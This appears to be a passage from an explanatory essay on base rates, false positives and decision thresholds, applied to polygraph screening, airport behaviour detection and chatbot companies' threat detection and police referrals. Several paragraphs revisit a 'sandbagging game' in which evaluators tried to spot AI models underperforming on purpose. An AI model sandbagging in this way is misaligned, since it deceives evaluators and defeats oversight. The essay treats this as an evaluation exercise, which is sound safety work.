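The general condition takes one line of algebra. Write *p* for the base rate, and suppose it is below one half. Betting on the base rate is right for a share 1 − *p* of cases. The test is right for a share equal to sensitivity × *p* + specificity × (1 − *p*), which is larger only if:

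$$\text{sensitivity} \times p > (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

The left side is the share of cases that are true flags, and the right side is the share that are false alarms. A test therefore beats the base rate only if more than half of its flags are right. This means its likelihood ratio has to exceed the odds against the condition. The clinics' test has a likelihood ratio of 8.75, which exceeds the odds of 3 to 1 in clinic B but not the 99 to 1 in clinic A. For a condition that affects one person in 10,000, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 9,999.

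Vrieze also gives figures for a real scale from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. With the cut-off at 100 and a base rate of 16%, half of the scale's flags were right and it classified 84% of people correctly, the same as if it had flagged no one. Lowering the cut-off to 90 reduced the share classified correctly to 74%. At a base rate of 45%, though, even the lower cut-off classified 82% correctly, compared with 55% for flagging no one.

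Very common outcomes cause the same problem. *Predictive validities* (2009) reports that if more than 70% of applicants would succeed anyway, admitting people at random gives more correct decisions than using an admissions test at almost every admission quota, even when test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with success.

Meehl and Rosen complained that the clinical psychology literature almost never reported base rates for such tests, which made it hard or impossible to judge whether most of them met the condition. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that they also noticed colleagues confusing a sign's sensitivity with its positive predictive value.

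By Meehl and Rosen's standard, the blue team in the sandbagging game would have done better in the first phase by not investigating and simply calling every model honest. The team judged one of the five models correctly, while that approach would have been right about three. But it would also have meant deploying both sandbaggers, the mistake the evaluators were there to prevent.

### When one mistake is worse than another

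The condition gives every mistake equal weight. Vrieze drops this assumption in an example about patients who have suicidal thoughts and a plan but deny that they intend to act. He assumes a suicide risk of about 1% in this group and invents figures for how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

In his first version, the loss is 100 for hospitalising a patient needlessly and 225 for failing to hospitalise one who goes on to die. The expected loss per patient is then 99 with hospitalisation and 2.25 without it. In the second version the losses are 1 and 1,000, so the expected loss is 0.99 with hospitalisation and 10 without it. Hospitalising everybody in the group is now the better policy, although 99 of every 100 admissions are needless.

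This is a sound argument that a low positive predictive value (PPV) does not by itself rule out acting on a flag. A doctor who predicted that every patient would survive would be right about 99% of these patients but would admit none of those who were going to die.

Vrieze's example gives little support to serious action, however. The answer changes mainly because the harm assigned to a needless admission falls from 100 to 1, which makes confining someone who was never going to die a thousandth as bad as a death. That seems too low for weeks on a locked ward, though it might be about right for a telephone call the next morning. The example also assumes that admission always prevents the suicide. Vrieze asks his students whose harm should count, how anyone would measure it, and whether the difficulty is a reason to ignore the question. Opponents of serious action can accept all of his arithmetic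 and argue that it supports the telephone call rather than admission.

### Looking for spies with a polygraph

The argument had an important test in the United States, where government agencies screen employees with the polygraph. It records heart rate and other bodily measures while a person answers questions, and an examiner looks for changes that may accompany lying. The Department of Energy paid the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the evidence.

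The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that polygraph tests had a median AUROC of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The National Academies' press release for the review, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), says that in investigations of a specific event, such as a crime, the tests can tell lies from truth at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly. Yet the reviewers advised the government not to rely on the polygraph to screen employees for spies.

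The base rate explains much of the difference. An imaginary test with an AUROC of 0.86, set to catch 80% of liars, will also flag about 25% of truthful people, assuming the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If one of five suspects has committed a theft, a suspect who fails the test has about a 45% chance of being the thief, which is a useful lead. If the same test is given to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, it will flag about eight spies and 2,500 truthful employees, so an employee who fails has only about a 0.3% chance of being a spy.

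| | Threshold set to catch 8 of 10 spies | Threshold set to catch 2 of 10 spies |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Spies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees flagged | about 2,460 | about 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.3% | 2% |

The lenient threshold flags a quarter of the workforce. The strict one clears nearly all the loyal staff but misses most of the spies, and 98% of the people it flags are still loyal. These figures may also overstate the test's accuracy, because they apply a laboratory result to screening. Much of the research concerns specific, known events, and a real spy may have trained for the test.

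According to the National Research Council, managers can either stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees for a better chance of catching a spy, or spend a great deal of time and money investigating everyone who fails the test. The second option treats the flag only as a reason to look further, and the numbers partly support it. Investigators would examine about 2,500 people instead of 10,000 and would still have eight of the ten spies among them. But they would have to clear about 300 loyal employees for each spy without harming those employees' careers.

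Private employers often did not take that care. Before Congress restricted polygraph tests, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered adverse consequences after wrongly failing them, according to Senate testimony reported in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). The estimate was given to legislators who were considering a ban, so it is best read as a rough indication of scale. Congress exempted government agencies from the ban. It later told the Department of Energy to revise its programme in light of the Council's review, but the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the screening to ending it.

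### Watching passengers at airports

The polygraph carries some information about lying. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had weaker evidence for its method when, in fiscal year 2007, it began deploying officers to watch airport passengers for behaviour that might reveal a threat. The programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), had cost about $900 million by November 2013, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, advised the TSA to limit further funding.

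GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of other studies), which together covered more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. People who tried to identify deception from behavioural indicators did no better than chance, or only slightly better. The auditors also interviewed experts and examined an April 2011 validation study by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. GAO found that problems with the study's method limited its usefulness, and that variation in how often officers referred passengers for further checks raised questions about the indicators. One natural explanation for this variation is that a referral depends as much on the officer as on the passenger.

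TSA therefore had another problem besides the rarity of attackers. A sign that appears about equally often in dangerous and harmless people has a likelihood ratio near 1, so seeing it barely changes the odds that someone is dangerous, and this would be true even if half the passengers were dangerous. This also limits the argument that a flag with a low PPV can justify a mild response. A few extra minutes of screening is a small burden, but if the flag carries no information, TSA could have picked passengers at random for the same benefit and saved the cost of the observers.

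DHS disagreed that TSA should limit the funding, partly because it disputed GAO's analysis of the indicators. GAO stood by its findings and asked Congress to consider the lack of validated evidence when it next decided the programme's funding. The department is partly right, because research on lying in general can't rule out that some particular behaviour picks out attackers. But TSA was the one claiming that such a behaviour exists, and GAO had already concluded in May 2010 that the agency deployed the programme without first validating it.

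### Missing context and too many reports

The debate extended to chatbots in 2026, when Canadian politicians considered making AI companies report threats of violence to the police. Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, opposes such a law in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute.

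Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions and internet providers to report child pornography on their systems. Diab thinks AI companies are in a different position because they would have to interpret language and predict what somebody will do, with far less information than the professionals who already find this hard. A clinician assessing a threat considers the person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, whereas a company has only fragments of conversation.

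Violence comes up often in chatbot conversations because people ask for help with crime novels and video game scenarios, or vent. A health ethics researcher at Simon Fraser University makes a similar argument in The Tyee (2026), observing that users routinely disclose violent thoughts to systems designed to respond warmly. The more common such talk is among harmless people, the higher the false positive rate of any detector that relies on it.

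Diab expects a legal duty to make this worse. A company that faced penalties for failing to report a threat, but none for reporting an innocent person, would lower its threshold for reporting. Geist (2026) also warns that liability over the reporting of private conversations creates its own risks.

More reports can lead the police to find fewer dangerous people. Suppose a company refers 200 users, of whom 20 are dangerous, and the police can properly investigate 500. They reach all 20. If a new law leads the company to refer 5,000 users, of whom 30 are dangerous, and the police choose 500 at random, they will reach about three of the 30. Real police forces wouldn't choose at random, and good sorting would recover some of the loss. But Diab argues that sorting requires context that the reports lack and the police would have to gather.

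The company's lack of context is a better argument against letting it decide alone than against letting it tell anyone. Suppose a flag has a likelihood ratio of 100. It would raise a user's risk from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. Police who know that the same user has been in repeated crises and has had access to guns might already put the risk at one in 1,000, and the flag would raise it to about one in 11. As Diab points out, the police had information of this kind before the Tumbler Ridge attack, though he concludes that the failure may lie in mental health care and crisis services.

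Some commentators want companies to report to an independent body of threat assessors, who would decide what to pass on to the police. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to an agency that works this way. Diab grants that such a body could reduce over-reporting, but objects that the assessors would still depend on companies scanning private conversations and would still be reading fragments. The objection about fragments would be much weaker if the assessors could consult police and health records, although that access would raise further privacy problems. Diab prefers voluntary standards developed with the police and health professionals.

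### The people wrongly flagged

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, predicts that OpenAI's looser criteria for referral will lead it to wrongly flag more users (CityNews, *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review*, 2026). After a meeting with Canada's AI minister in early March, OpenAI also agreed to review past cases, which gives it old conversations to judge by the new standard too. Leyton-Brown cites as precedents no-fly lists, which barred innocent people who then struggled to get their names removed, and automatic reports of child pornography that caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath.

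In a 2022 case, Google flagged parents over photographs of their child taken for a medical purpose. A classifier can correctly detect a naked child in such a photograph, but the parents' innocence depends on why they took it and whom they meant to show it to, which the image doesn't show. A more accurate image classifier would therefore have flagged them too. Suspicion of child abuse can do a family lasting harm even if investigators later clear the parents.

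Supporters of action can answer that a flagged person is far more likely than the average user to have the target condition. If the base rate is one in 10,000 and the flag has a likelihood ratio of 100, the person is about a hundred times as likely to have it, but 99% of flags are still wrong. Both figures are accurate, and people tend to quote the one that suits their case. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises clinical research for a similar habit of emphasising relative over absolute risk, which it considers hard to justify when somebody has to make a decision.

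The absolute figure is the right one for a decision about one person, because an officer sent to a flagged person's home has a 1% chance of finding what the flag indicated. The hundredfold increase is more useful for deciding which accounts to review. With a sensitivity of 80%, this detector would flag fewer than 1% of users, and those accounts would include four-fifths of the true cases.

Further evidence can raise the probability that a positive result is correct. Vrieze describes a second, independent test with a likelihood ratio of 14. In clinic A, a patient who tests positive on both has about a 55% chance of being ill, up from 8% after the first test. But Vrieze warns that independent and valid evidence is rare. A reviewer who reads the same conversation as the classifier can correct some of its mistakes, but the story that misled the classifier may also mislead the reviewer.

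### Users who stop talking

Diab also worries that people who use chatbots to explore difficult emotions will hold back, or stop, if they think a remark could bring the police. Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a student there, develop this argument in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, though they apply it to suicide and mental health, not violence. They write that more than a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and that people are often more candid with a computer because nobody is there to judge them. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, and one reason is fear of being treated or detained without consent. The same fear keeps some people from calling 988, the national crisis line, even though the service describes police involvement as a last resort.

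Miers and Yeh also question whether a mild response does little harm. A company that might be liable for a suicide has good reason to show a crisis line's number at the first hint of distress, because doing so costs it almost nothing. They argue that the message can cause shame and deepen hopelessness, and that it frustrates people who already know the number. Ending the conversation can have the same effect. If they are right, even a mild response does some harm to each of the many people wrongly flagged, and a company should count that harm before it sets a very low threshold.

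Miers and Yeh have stronger evidence on why people value chatbots than on what would drive them away. In a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another, 13% of respondents aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found the advice helpful. Both results are self-reported, and neither measures how people behave once they learn that a company may contact the police. The comparison with crisis lines suggests that users would probably be less candid, but it doesn't show how much less. Miers and Yeh also assumed that chatbot companies generally don't contact the police, which is no longer true of OpenAI. OpenAI could now check whether its users wrote less about distress or violence after its referrals became widely known.

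A loss of candour would also make the detector's flags less reliable, because somebody planning an attack has more reason to stop writing about attacks than a novelist does. If half the plotters went silent and the novelists carried on, the company would catch half as many plotters but raise as many false alarms, and a PPV of 1% would fall to about 0.5%.

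## The case for matching the response to the evidence

Two people can agree that 1% of a company's flags are right and still disagree about whether to act on them, often because they have different actions in mind. A 1% chance that someone is suicidal is probably enough to justify showing them the number of a crisis line, but few people would send the police on the same evidence. A third position is therefore that the response to a flag should depend on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

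### When acting is worth it

Suppose a company can either act on a flagged case or leave it alone. Let *p* be the probability that the case is a true one, *b* the net benefit of acting on a true case, and *c* the net cost of acting on an innocent one. Both are measured against leaving the case alone. On average, acting gains *p* × *b* and loses (1 − *p*) × *c*, so it is worthwhile when:

$$p \times b > (1 - p) \times c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{c + b}$$

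The value of *b* depends on both how bad the outcome would be and how well the action prevents it. A police visit that rarely prevents suicide has a small *b*, even though suicide is a terrible outcome.

Much of the disagreement about early action is about the ratio of *c* to *b*. When *c* and *b* are equal, the rule gives Meehl and Rosen's condition that more than half of a test's flags must be right. In the earlier example of police checks that prevent one attack in ten, *b* is a hundred times *c*, so the threshold is about 1%. Vrieze's two sets of losses for hospitalising suicidal patients give thresholds of 31% and 0.1%. His patients' risk of 1% lies between them, so the two sets led to different answers.

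When several actions are available, each has its own threshold. Suppose a company has flagged a user for suicide risk and can show a crisis-line message, alert a contact the user has chosen, or ask the police to visit. (In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name such a contact.) The harms and benefits below are invented, in units where a needless message does 1 unit of harm.

| Action | Cost if the user is not at risk (*c*) | Benefit if the user is at risk (*b*) | Better than nothing above | Best of the three |
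|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line message | 1 | 199 | 0.5% | from 0.5% to 1.1% |
| Alert to a chosen contact | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | from 1.1% to 19% |
| Police visit | 200 | 1,800 | 10% | above 19% |

The last column differs from the one before it because a company with a good milder option, here alerting a contact, should compare the police visit with that option. At a probability of 15%, the visit is worth 100 units on average, which is better than doing nothing, but the alert is worth about 142. Having a contact to alert nearly doubles the evidence needed to justify sending the police.

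These thresholds change if the estimated harms change. Miers and Yeh argue that a crisis-line message can itself cause shame. If a needless message did 10 units of harm instead of 1, its threshold would rise from 0.5% to almost 5%. A gentler way to follow up lowers the threshold. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, suggest that a less invasive needle biopsy for breast cancer may have led doctors to act on weaker evidence, because a false alarm now does less harm. Sending a mental health worker in ordinary clothes might similarly lower the threshold for acting on flags about users.

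The rule applies to AI models too. Before the blue team in the sandbagging game could retrain copies of the models, it put the chance that Cedar was sandbagging at 25% and recommended deploying it. Under the rule, that recommendation was right only if needlessly holding back an honest model is at least a third as bad as the harm avoided by holding back a sandbagger. Retraining a copy takes some computing time and harms nobody, so a 25% suspicion was ample reason to retrain one once the game allowed it.

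### Where to set the detector

So far *p* has been the probability after the flag. To set a detector's threshold, an engineer has to work backwards from the action to the score. Swets and colleagues give a formula for this that dates from 1954 and the theory of signal detection. In the notation used here, with *p*₀ for the base rate, the detector should flag a case when the likelihood ratio of its score exceeds:

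$$\frac{1 - p_0}{p_0} \times \frac{c}{b}$$

The first factor is the odds against the condition before anyone looks at the score. If one user in 10,000 is at risk and the alternative is doing nothing, the invented figures above require a likelihood ratio of about 50 to justify the crisis-line message and 1,111 to justify the police visit. The two responses therefore need different thresholds.

A threshold that suits one use of a test may not suit another. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers of HIV tests chose their thresholds when laboratories were using the tests to screen donated blood, and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Throwing away a pint of good blood is a much smaller mistake than telling a healthy person they may have HIV. Infection rates also differed, from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 at methadone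 clinics. Even if each kind of error did the same harm in both groups, the best threshold would fall from a likelihood ratio of around 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic patients. A chatbot company would repeat the mistake if it tuned a classifier to decide when to show a crisis line and then used the same cut-off to decide whose account to close.

### A classifier and a reviewer

Few companies would call the police because of a classifier's flag alone, so it matters how much evidence a second review adds. Suppose that 100 out of a million accounts belong to people with the target condition. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 90 of them, along with 9,999 innocent accounts, so about 0.9% of its flags would be correct.

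A human reviewer then reads all 10,089 flagged accounts. Suppose the reviewer recognises 80% of the true cases and correctly dismisses 95% of the others. That leaves 72 true cases and about 500 innocent ones, so about 13% of the upheld flags are correct, roughly fourteen times the share before review. But the reviewer also wrongly dismisses 18 true cases. The whole process has a sensitivity of 72%, and no reviewer could have raised it above 90%, because the classifier had already missed ten true cases.

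HIV screening is a close parallel. Swets and colleagues cite a 1991 estimate for a company that screens its employees for HIV, where about three in 1,000 are infected. An employee who tested positive on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test had a 13% chance of having the virus.

Whether 13% is good enough depends on the action, and a measure called *net benefit* puts the two together. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 as part of a method called decision curve analysis, because the usual measures of accuracy don't reveal whether using a test does any good. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula:

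$$\text{net benefit} = \text{sensitivity} \times p_0 - (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p_0) \times w$$

Here *w* is the odds at the threshold probability, which is the lowest probability at which one would act. By the rule above, *w* equals *c* / *b*. The formula therefore counts the true cases a policy catches and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them into the same currency. Doing nothing scores zero. Multiplied by a million, the results for the example are:

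| Lowest probability at which one would act | Act on every classifier flag | Act only on flags the reviewer upholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 71 |
| 0.5% (crisis-line message) | 40 | 69 |
| 10% (police visit, if the alternative is nothing) | −1,021 | 16 |
| 19% (police visit, if a contact is available) | −2,255 | −45 |

Opponents of serious action are right that, on these figures, sending the police to everyone the classifier flagged would be a disaster. A police visit becomes worthwhile after review, but only if there is no chosen contact to alert. Review does harm in the top row, where a false alarm matters so little that the 18 lost cases outweigh thousands of them. The table also leaves out the cost and time of reading 10,089 accounts. A company could reasonably show the crisis line at once and wait to do anything more serious until a person has read the conversation.

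### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

The jump from 0.9% to 13% assumes that the reviewer dismisses the classifier's false alarms as reliably as innocent conversations in general. This is unlikely, because the classifier has already cleared the easy cases. Those it flags are disproportionately realistic fiction, dark jokes and furious venting, which can mislead a person too.

Suppose 2,000 of the 9,999 false alarms are so realistic that the reviewer upholds half of them, while dismissing 95% of the rest. The reviewer then upholds cases against about 1,400 innocent accounts instead of 500, and the share of upheld cases that are right falls from 13% to 5%. If the reviewer upheld every false alarm the classifier raised, the review would add nothing. Swets and colleagues note more generally that counting the same information twice doubles its apparent weight and distorts the estimate.

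The overlap can help with true cases, because a plotter who writes bluntly enough to set off the classifier may also be easy for a person to recognise. The reviewer may therefore catch more than 80% of those cases, but this would add at most 18, while the false alarms number in the thousands. A reviewer helps most by using evidence the classifier did not use, such as the user's earlier conversations, a second account or a photograph.

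### OpenAI's stages

OpenAI's real process has more steps. After automated detection and a first human reading, cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Only a limited subset of cases reaches this stage, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones. The last stage is referral to the police. Brian Fishman, the company's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry that experts in the legal team judge which cases to refer, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*.

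As a milder response, the company may contact parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, though the parents cannot read the conversations. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* describes further steps that OpenAI announced in October 2026. If recent conversations show signs of possible violence, ChatGPT may answer even innocent-looking questions more cautiously. In serious cases it can end the conversation, and repeated episodes can lead to a temporary suspension. These responses more or less match the graduated scale that the rule recommends, and the milder ones need much less evidence than a referral.

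OpenAI's account of the process gives no error rate for any stage and no count of how many cases pass from one stage to the next. Outsiders can't tell whether the deeper investigation removes most of the remaining false alarms or mostly repeats the reviewer's reading. Each added stage can also lose true cases. Harrison Dupré recounts in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that the classifier flagged the Tumbler Ridge account and several of the people who read it wanted to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders stopped them.

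The first Community Safety Report will cover the second half of 2026 and include data and anonymised examples, according to TecnoAndroid. Counts for each stage would be useful but easy to misread. In the worked example, the reviewer upholds 572 of 10,089 flags, or 5.7%, although only 0.9% of the flags are correct. Treating the share upheld as the classifier's precision would therefore give a figure about six times too high. To estimate how many true cases its reviewers miss, OpenAI would need independent readers to check a random sample of the flags those reviewers dismissed.

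### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is known to have reported two users' conversations to the police in 2026. Brinsa, a commentator on AI, reconstructs the timing of one report in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). On Friday 14 August, a user in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and closed the account. A spokesperson later said the process had worked as intended. The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September nobody had arrested or charged him.

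Four days is a long delay if the threat was imminent. Delay lowers *b* in the rule because a visit can't prevent a shooting that has already happened. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic also withheld the transcripts from the police, so officers had to rely on the company's summary of what the man had said.

The other user, a woman in Florida, told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and she mentioned a new gun the next day. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the conversation, its review team read it, and the company reported it. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge for a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. She said she used Claude as a diary.

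The outcomes don't show that Florida was a correct referral or that San Francisco was a false alarm. The Florida charge is for making the threat, so even a conviction would mainly establish that the defendant wrote the messages, which Anthropic already knew. It would not establish that she meant to attack anyone. Similarly, the absence of a charge in San Francisco does not establish that the man was joking.

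Tom's Hardware also describes an arrest in San Antonio over questions about shooting at an elementary school, typed into an Anthropic chatbot on 11 August. The FBI alerted the police, but it isn't clear who alerted the FBI. Anthropic's report on government requests doesn't show how many referrals there have been, because it excludes those the company makes on its own initiative. Anthropic's privacy policy permits disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Brinsa objects that the policy describes what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or on how much evidence.

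### What appeals measure

Anthropic does publish figures for a more common response, closing an account. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and the campaign page No AI Lockout quotes the company's figures for appeals and reversals in that period. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the figures for late 2024.

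| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals upheld | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the company bans. The 0.37% in the last column is not that rate, because the table omits the innocent accounts the company left alone. At best, reversals could measure the share of bans that were wrong, and they measure even that poorly.

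Wrongful bans are hard to count, mainly because more than 96% of bans led to no appeal. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. If the users who appealed were typical of everyone banned, and the staff who heard the appeals were always right, there were about 1.2 million. Neither set of assumptions is believable. Someone who opened hundreds of accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal, while an innocent user may appeal at once or move to another chatbot. The staff who decide appeals also make mistakes, particularly if they read the same conversation that misled the first reviewer.

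The bans also have very different causes. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated breaches of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, and account creation in countries the company does not serve. Reversing a ban over someone's location does not show how well Anthropic recognises threats. Some reversals in one period may also be of bans issued in the previous period.

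The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026, while bans rose almost eightfold. The company's detectors may have become less accurate as it banned more people, but it may equally have started judging appeals more leniently or banning a different kind of account. Appeals can't be used to measure how many accounts the detectors missed, because only people whose accounts were banned appeal.

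### Do people correct the machine?

Human review is supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes, but it could fail if reviewers accept its output without question, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The evidence Swets and colleagues collected is mixed and comes from other professions.

In one study, general radiologists read mammograms unaided and reached an AUROC of 0.81. Months later they read the same images, rated a checklist of features, and saw a computer's estimate of the chance of cancer before giving their own. Their AUROC rose to 0.87. The computer's rule, applied to the radiologists' ratings, scored 0.85 on its own, so they did slightly better than they would have by copying it. Local meteorologists also consistently improve on computer forecasts of temperature and rain by adjusting them for their area.

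Predicting violence has gone less well. The developers of a widely studied Canadian scale for offenders at first thought that clinicians might improve its estimates by adjusting them, but later concluded that adjustments made them worse. Others still defend a clinician's right to adjust, citing Meehl's old example in which a formula gives an 84% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tomorrow, but the clinician knows he has just broken his leg. An explicit threat against a named person might justify an adjustment in the same way, since such threats are too rare for the scales to include, but specialists disagree about whether the comparison is a good one.

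A chat reviewer's job looks more like predicting violence than forecasting rain. Weather forecasters often have information that arrived after the computer model ran, and they find out the next day whether they were right. A reviewer usually has only the same text the classifier processed, and seldom learns what the user went on to do. Reviewers therefore find it hard to improve, or to notice if they habitually defer to the flag.

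Reviewers may also disagree about how much evidence is enough. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens, some with cracks, to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them. The 121 technicians who used ultrasound inspected the same specimens, but their false positive rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%. Average accuracy differed greatly between bases, although technicians at the same base were fairly consistent. The study didn't involve chatbots, but a company with several review teams should probably worry about similar differences between them. It could check by having every team read the same set of conversations, including some that the classifier had not flagged, without revealing which ones were flagged. If reviewers judge a conversation concerning more often when they know the classifier flagged it, they are deferring to the classifier.

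### Whose costs?

An obvious objection to these calculations is that nobody knows *c* and *b*. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy for breast cancer, states that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. A chatbot company is unlikely to be able to quantify the harm of a needless police visit if doctors can't quantify the harm of a needless treatment.

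Part of the answer is that the rule needs only the ratio of the two, and often only a rough range for it. *Decision curve analysis* explains that the method shows net benefit across every threshold a reasonable person might hold. In the worked example, sending the police to the cases the reviewer upholds is better than doing nothing for anyone whose threshold is below about 13%. Someone who would act at 2% and someone who would act at 10% can therefore support the same policy without agreeing on a threshold. A person who insists on 20% would reject it unless the false alarms fell from 500 to 288 with the same 72 true cases.

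The more serious part of the objection is that mistakes harm different people. A wrongly flagged user gets the police visit and a victim suffers the missed attack, while the company is harmed only through lawsuits and bad publicity. If the company sets the threshold alone, it will tend to use its own *c* and *b*. In the San Francisco case, the person threatened was the head of the company that made the referral, so Anthropic, unusually, stood to suffer directly from a miss. That does not mean it applied a lower standard than it would have for a stranger, but nobody can check without a published threshold, which is a good reason to set one before a case arises.

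Adding up harms and benefits also ignores the objection that some harms to innocent people should not be traded against benefits to others at all. Swets and colleagues describe a goal that fits this view better, which is to set the highest tolerable false positive rate and then catch as many true cases as possible within it. A society that accepts at most 100 needless police visits per million users is setting a maximum false positive rate of 0.01%. The example's classifier and reviewer together produce five times that many, so they would have to apply a stricter threshold and would miss more attacks. How many needless visits to accept is a political decision, and at present the companies make it themselves.

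## How rare the flagged behaviours are

Opponents of serious action usually assume a very small base rate, such as one in 10,000. At that rate, only about 1% of a test's flags are right, even with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If the true rate were 15 in 10,000, about 13% of the same test's flags would be right, and the case for early action would be much stronger. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the base rate, which someone could in principle measure. This is difficult in practice because most of the available rates are based on counts of flags, which can differ greatly from the number of true cases.

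### OpenAI's estimates for its users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 15 in 10,000 weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This was one of three areas for which the company published estimates.

| | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
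| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of the signs in each area, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how often real conversations matched. The two figures for suicide have different definitions, so the gap between them does not show how many messages a typical suicidal user sends. One person can show signs in more than one of the three areas, so adding the percentages would count some people twice. None of the figures covers planned violence, the main subject of the argument about police referrals.

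Among 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. A flagged behaviour can be rare as a share of users and still involve more people than any team of reviewers could contact.

OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially. It warns that when a condition is this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot, and that its later measurements may not be comparable with these.

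### From flags to true cases

False positives can make a rare condition look more common than it is. Suppose a system flags 150 of every 100,000 users, or 0.15%. If its specificity is 99.9%, it flags about 100 users who don't have the condition, so only about 50 flags are correct. If its sensitivity is 80%, those 50 are four-fifths of the true cases, which number about 63. The true rate is then about 0.06%, less than half the flagged rate.

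The same reasoning works for any error rates. The flagged rate is the true flags plus the false alarms, that is, sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the true rate. Solving for *p* gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$p = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With 0.15% of users flagged and an assumed sensitivity of 80%, the results are:

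| Assumed specificity | True rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19% | 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.18% | 93% |
| 99.95% | 0.13% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 33% |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering specificity by 0.15 percentage points can reduce the estimated true rate from nearly two people in a thousand to zero. Sensitivity matters less here. At 99.9% specificity, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 50% raises the estimated true rate from 0.06% to 0.10%.

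OpenAI did not publish either error rate with its estimates or say whether it had corrected the figures for these errors. If 0.15% is an uncorrected flag rate, any row of the table could be correct.

A raw count of 0.15% would still mean that OpenAI's false positive rate per user is at most about 0.15%, several times lower than the 1% that sceptical examples tend to assume. For any specificity below 99.85%, the formula gives an impossible negative rate. A system that wrongly flagged 0.2% of users without the condition would flag more than 0.15% of all users, barring a fluke of sampling.

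Small errors also matter in comparisons between years. If an update raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, the share of users flagged would rise from 0.15% to about 0.2%. That would look like a third more people in distress, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

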